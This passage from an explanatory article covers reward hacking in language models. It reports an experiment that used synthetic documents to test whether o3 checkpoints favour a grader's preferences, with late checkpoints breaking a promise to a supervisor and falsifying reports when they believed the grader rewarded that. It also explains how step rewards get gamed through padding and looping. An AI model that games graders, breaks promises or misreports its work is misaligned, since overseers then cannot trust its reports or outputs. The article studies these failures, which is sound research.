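1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
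2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may treat them as the user's preferences too, and follow them to help the user. The documents describe only each authority's preferences, never how AI models behave, so the model can't copy behaviour from them.

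If G is the grader, D is the other authority and f is one of two options, the measure is

gap = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − logit R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

Here R is the fraction of the time the model chooses f, and logit R is log [R / (1 − R)]. A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and then tried to tell which was which. This mostly worked, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect its training hadn't fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

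They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Most tests concerned coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, where both options work equally well. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

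In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completion and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. In the other set, this was reversed.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference in odds |
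|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 times |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 times |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time under one belief, so its broken promises under the other belief weren't a capability failure. In a second test, where the model could get ahead by falsifying reports, its behavior under the two beliefs also differed slightly at the early checkpoint and greatly at the late one.

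The researchers also compared models before and after they were trained to hack rewards. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Kimi may have learned to hack mostly through fixed habits, which wouldn't depend on its beliefs about the grader. It may also have been worse at recalling the documents, or have had a different idea of what a grader is.

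That uncertainty limits what a small gap can show. The researchers report that models often failed to recall the documents in some tasks, so a model could care about the grader and still show little change. A large gap is more informative, though a later checkpoint might also have absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations for the increase and found none adequate. At the early checkpoint, the documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate under both beliefs, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the model more honest overall.

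The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. The results cover code style and honesty under pressure, not the skipped work that Greenblatt describes. They show that RL can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks a grader wants, but they don't show how many everyday failures this explains.

### The cost of rewarding steps

Rewarding individual steps makes credit assignment easier, but every extra score is another judgement that a model can exploit. Even if a grader misjudges only 1% of steps, most attempts with 100 steps will contain at least one misjudged step. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but mistakes that consistently favour one kind of step are more dangerous because training will make that kind more common.

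Even when a reward is accurate at each step, a model can raise it without getting closer to the goal. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle through the same few targets instead of finishing the race. Similarly, if a grader rewards the share of correct steps in a written solution, a model can raise its score by padding. A solution with six correct steps out of ten gets 60%. If the model adds ten trivial but correct steps, it gets 80% without coming any closer to the answer.

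In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, step rewards seemed to reduce hacking, and the best mixture gave the steps four times the weight of the final answer. With those weights, a wrong answer with 95% correct steps scores 0.76, while a right answer with 60% correct steps scores 0.68. This ranking is sensible if the step scores are reliable, as they were in those experiments. If another model supplies the step scores, a wrong answer whose steps merely look convincing can outrank a right one.

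Scoring each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success offers some protection. If V₀ is the estimate at the start and V_T the estimate at the end, the step scores add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_(T−1)) = V_T − V₀

When each step is scored by how much it changes the estimated result, the intermediate estimates cancel out in the total, so padding or going in circles can't raise it. If the true result replaces the last estimate, errors in the intermediate estimates don't change which attempts score best. This works only if training credits each step with all the scores that follow it. If training uses only each step's own score, it can still reinforce an overrated step, because the correction falls on a later one. The final result also needs a reliable grader.

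Work that is hard to check often has no such grader. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when training rewards human approval, the remaining mistakes will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Having reviewers approve each step helps if steps are easier to judge than the finished work, as Uesato and colleagues suspected was true of arithmetic. But in an office project, each email search and draft paragraph may look reasonable even though the agent has missed the file that matters. Developers can watch for this by having independent reviewers check a sample of finished work and keeping their verdicts out of training. If step scores rise but the independent verdicts don't improve, the model is probably learning to get steps approved without doing the work better.
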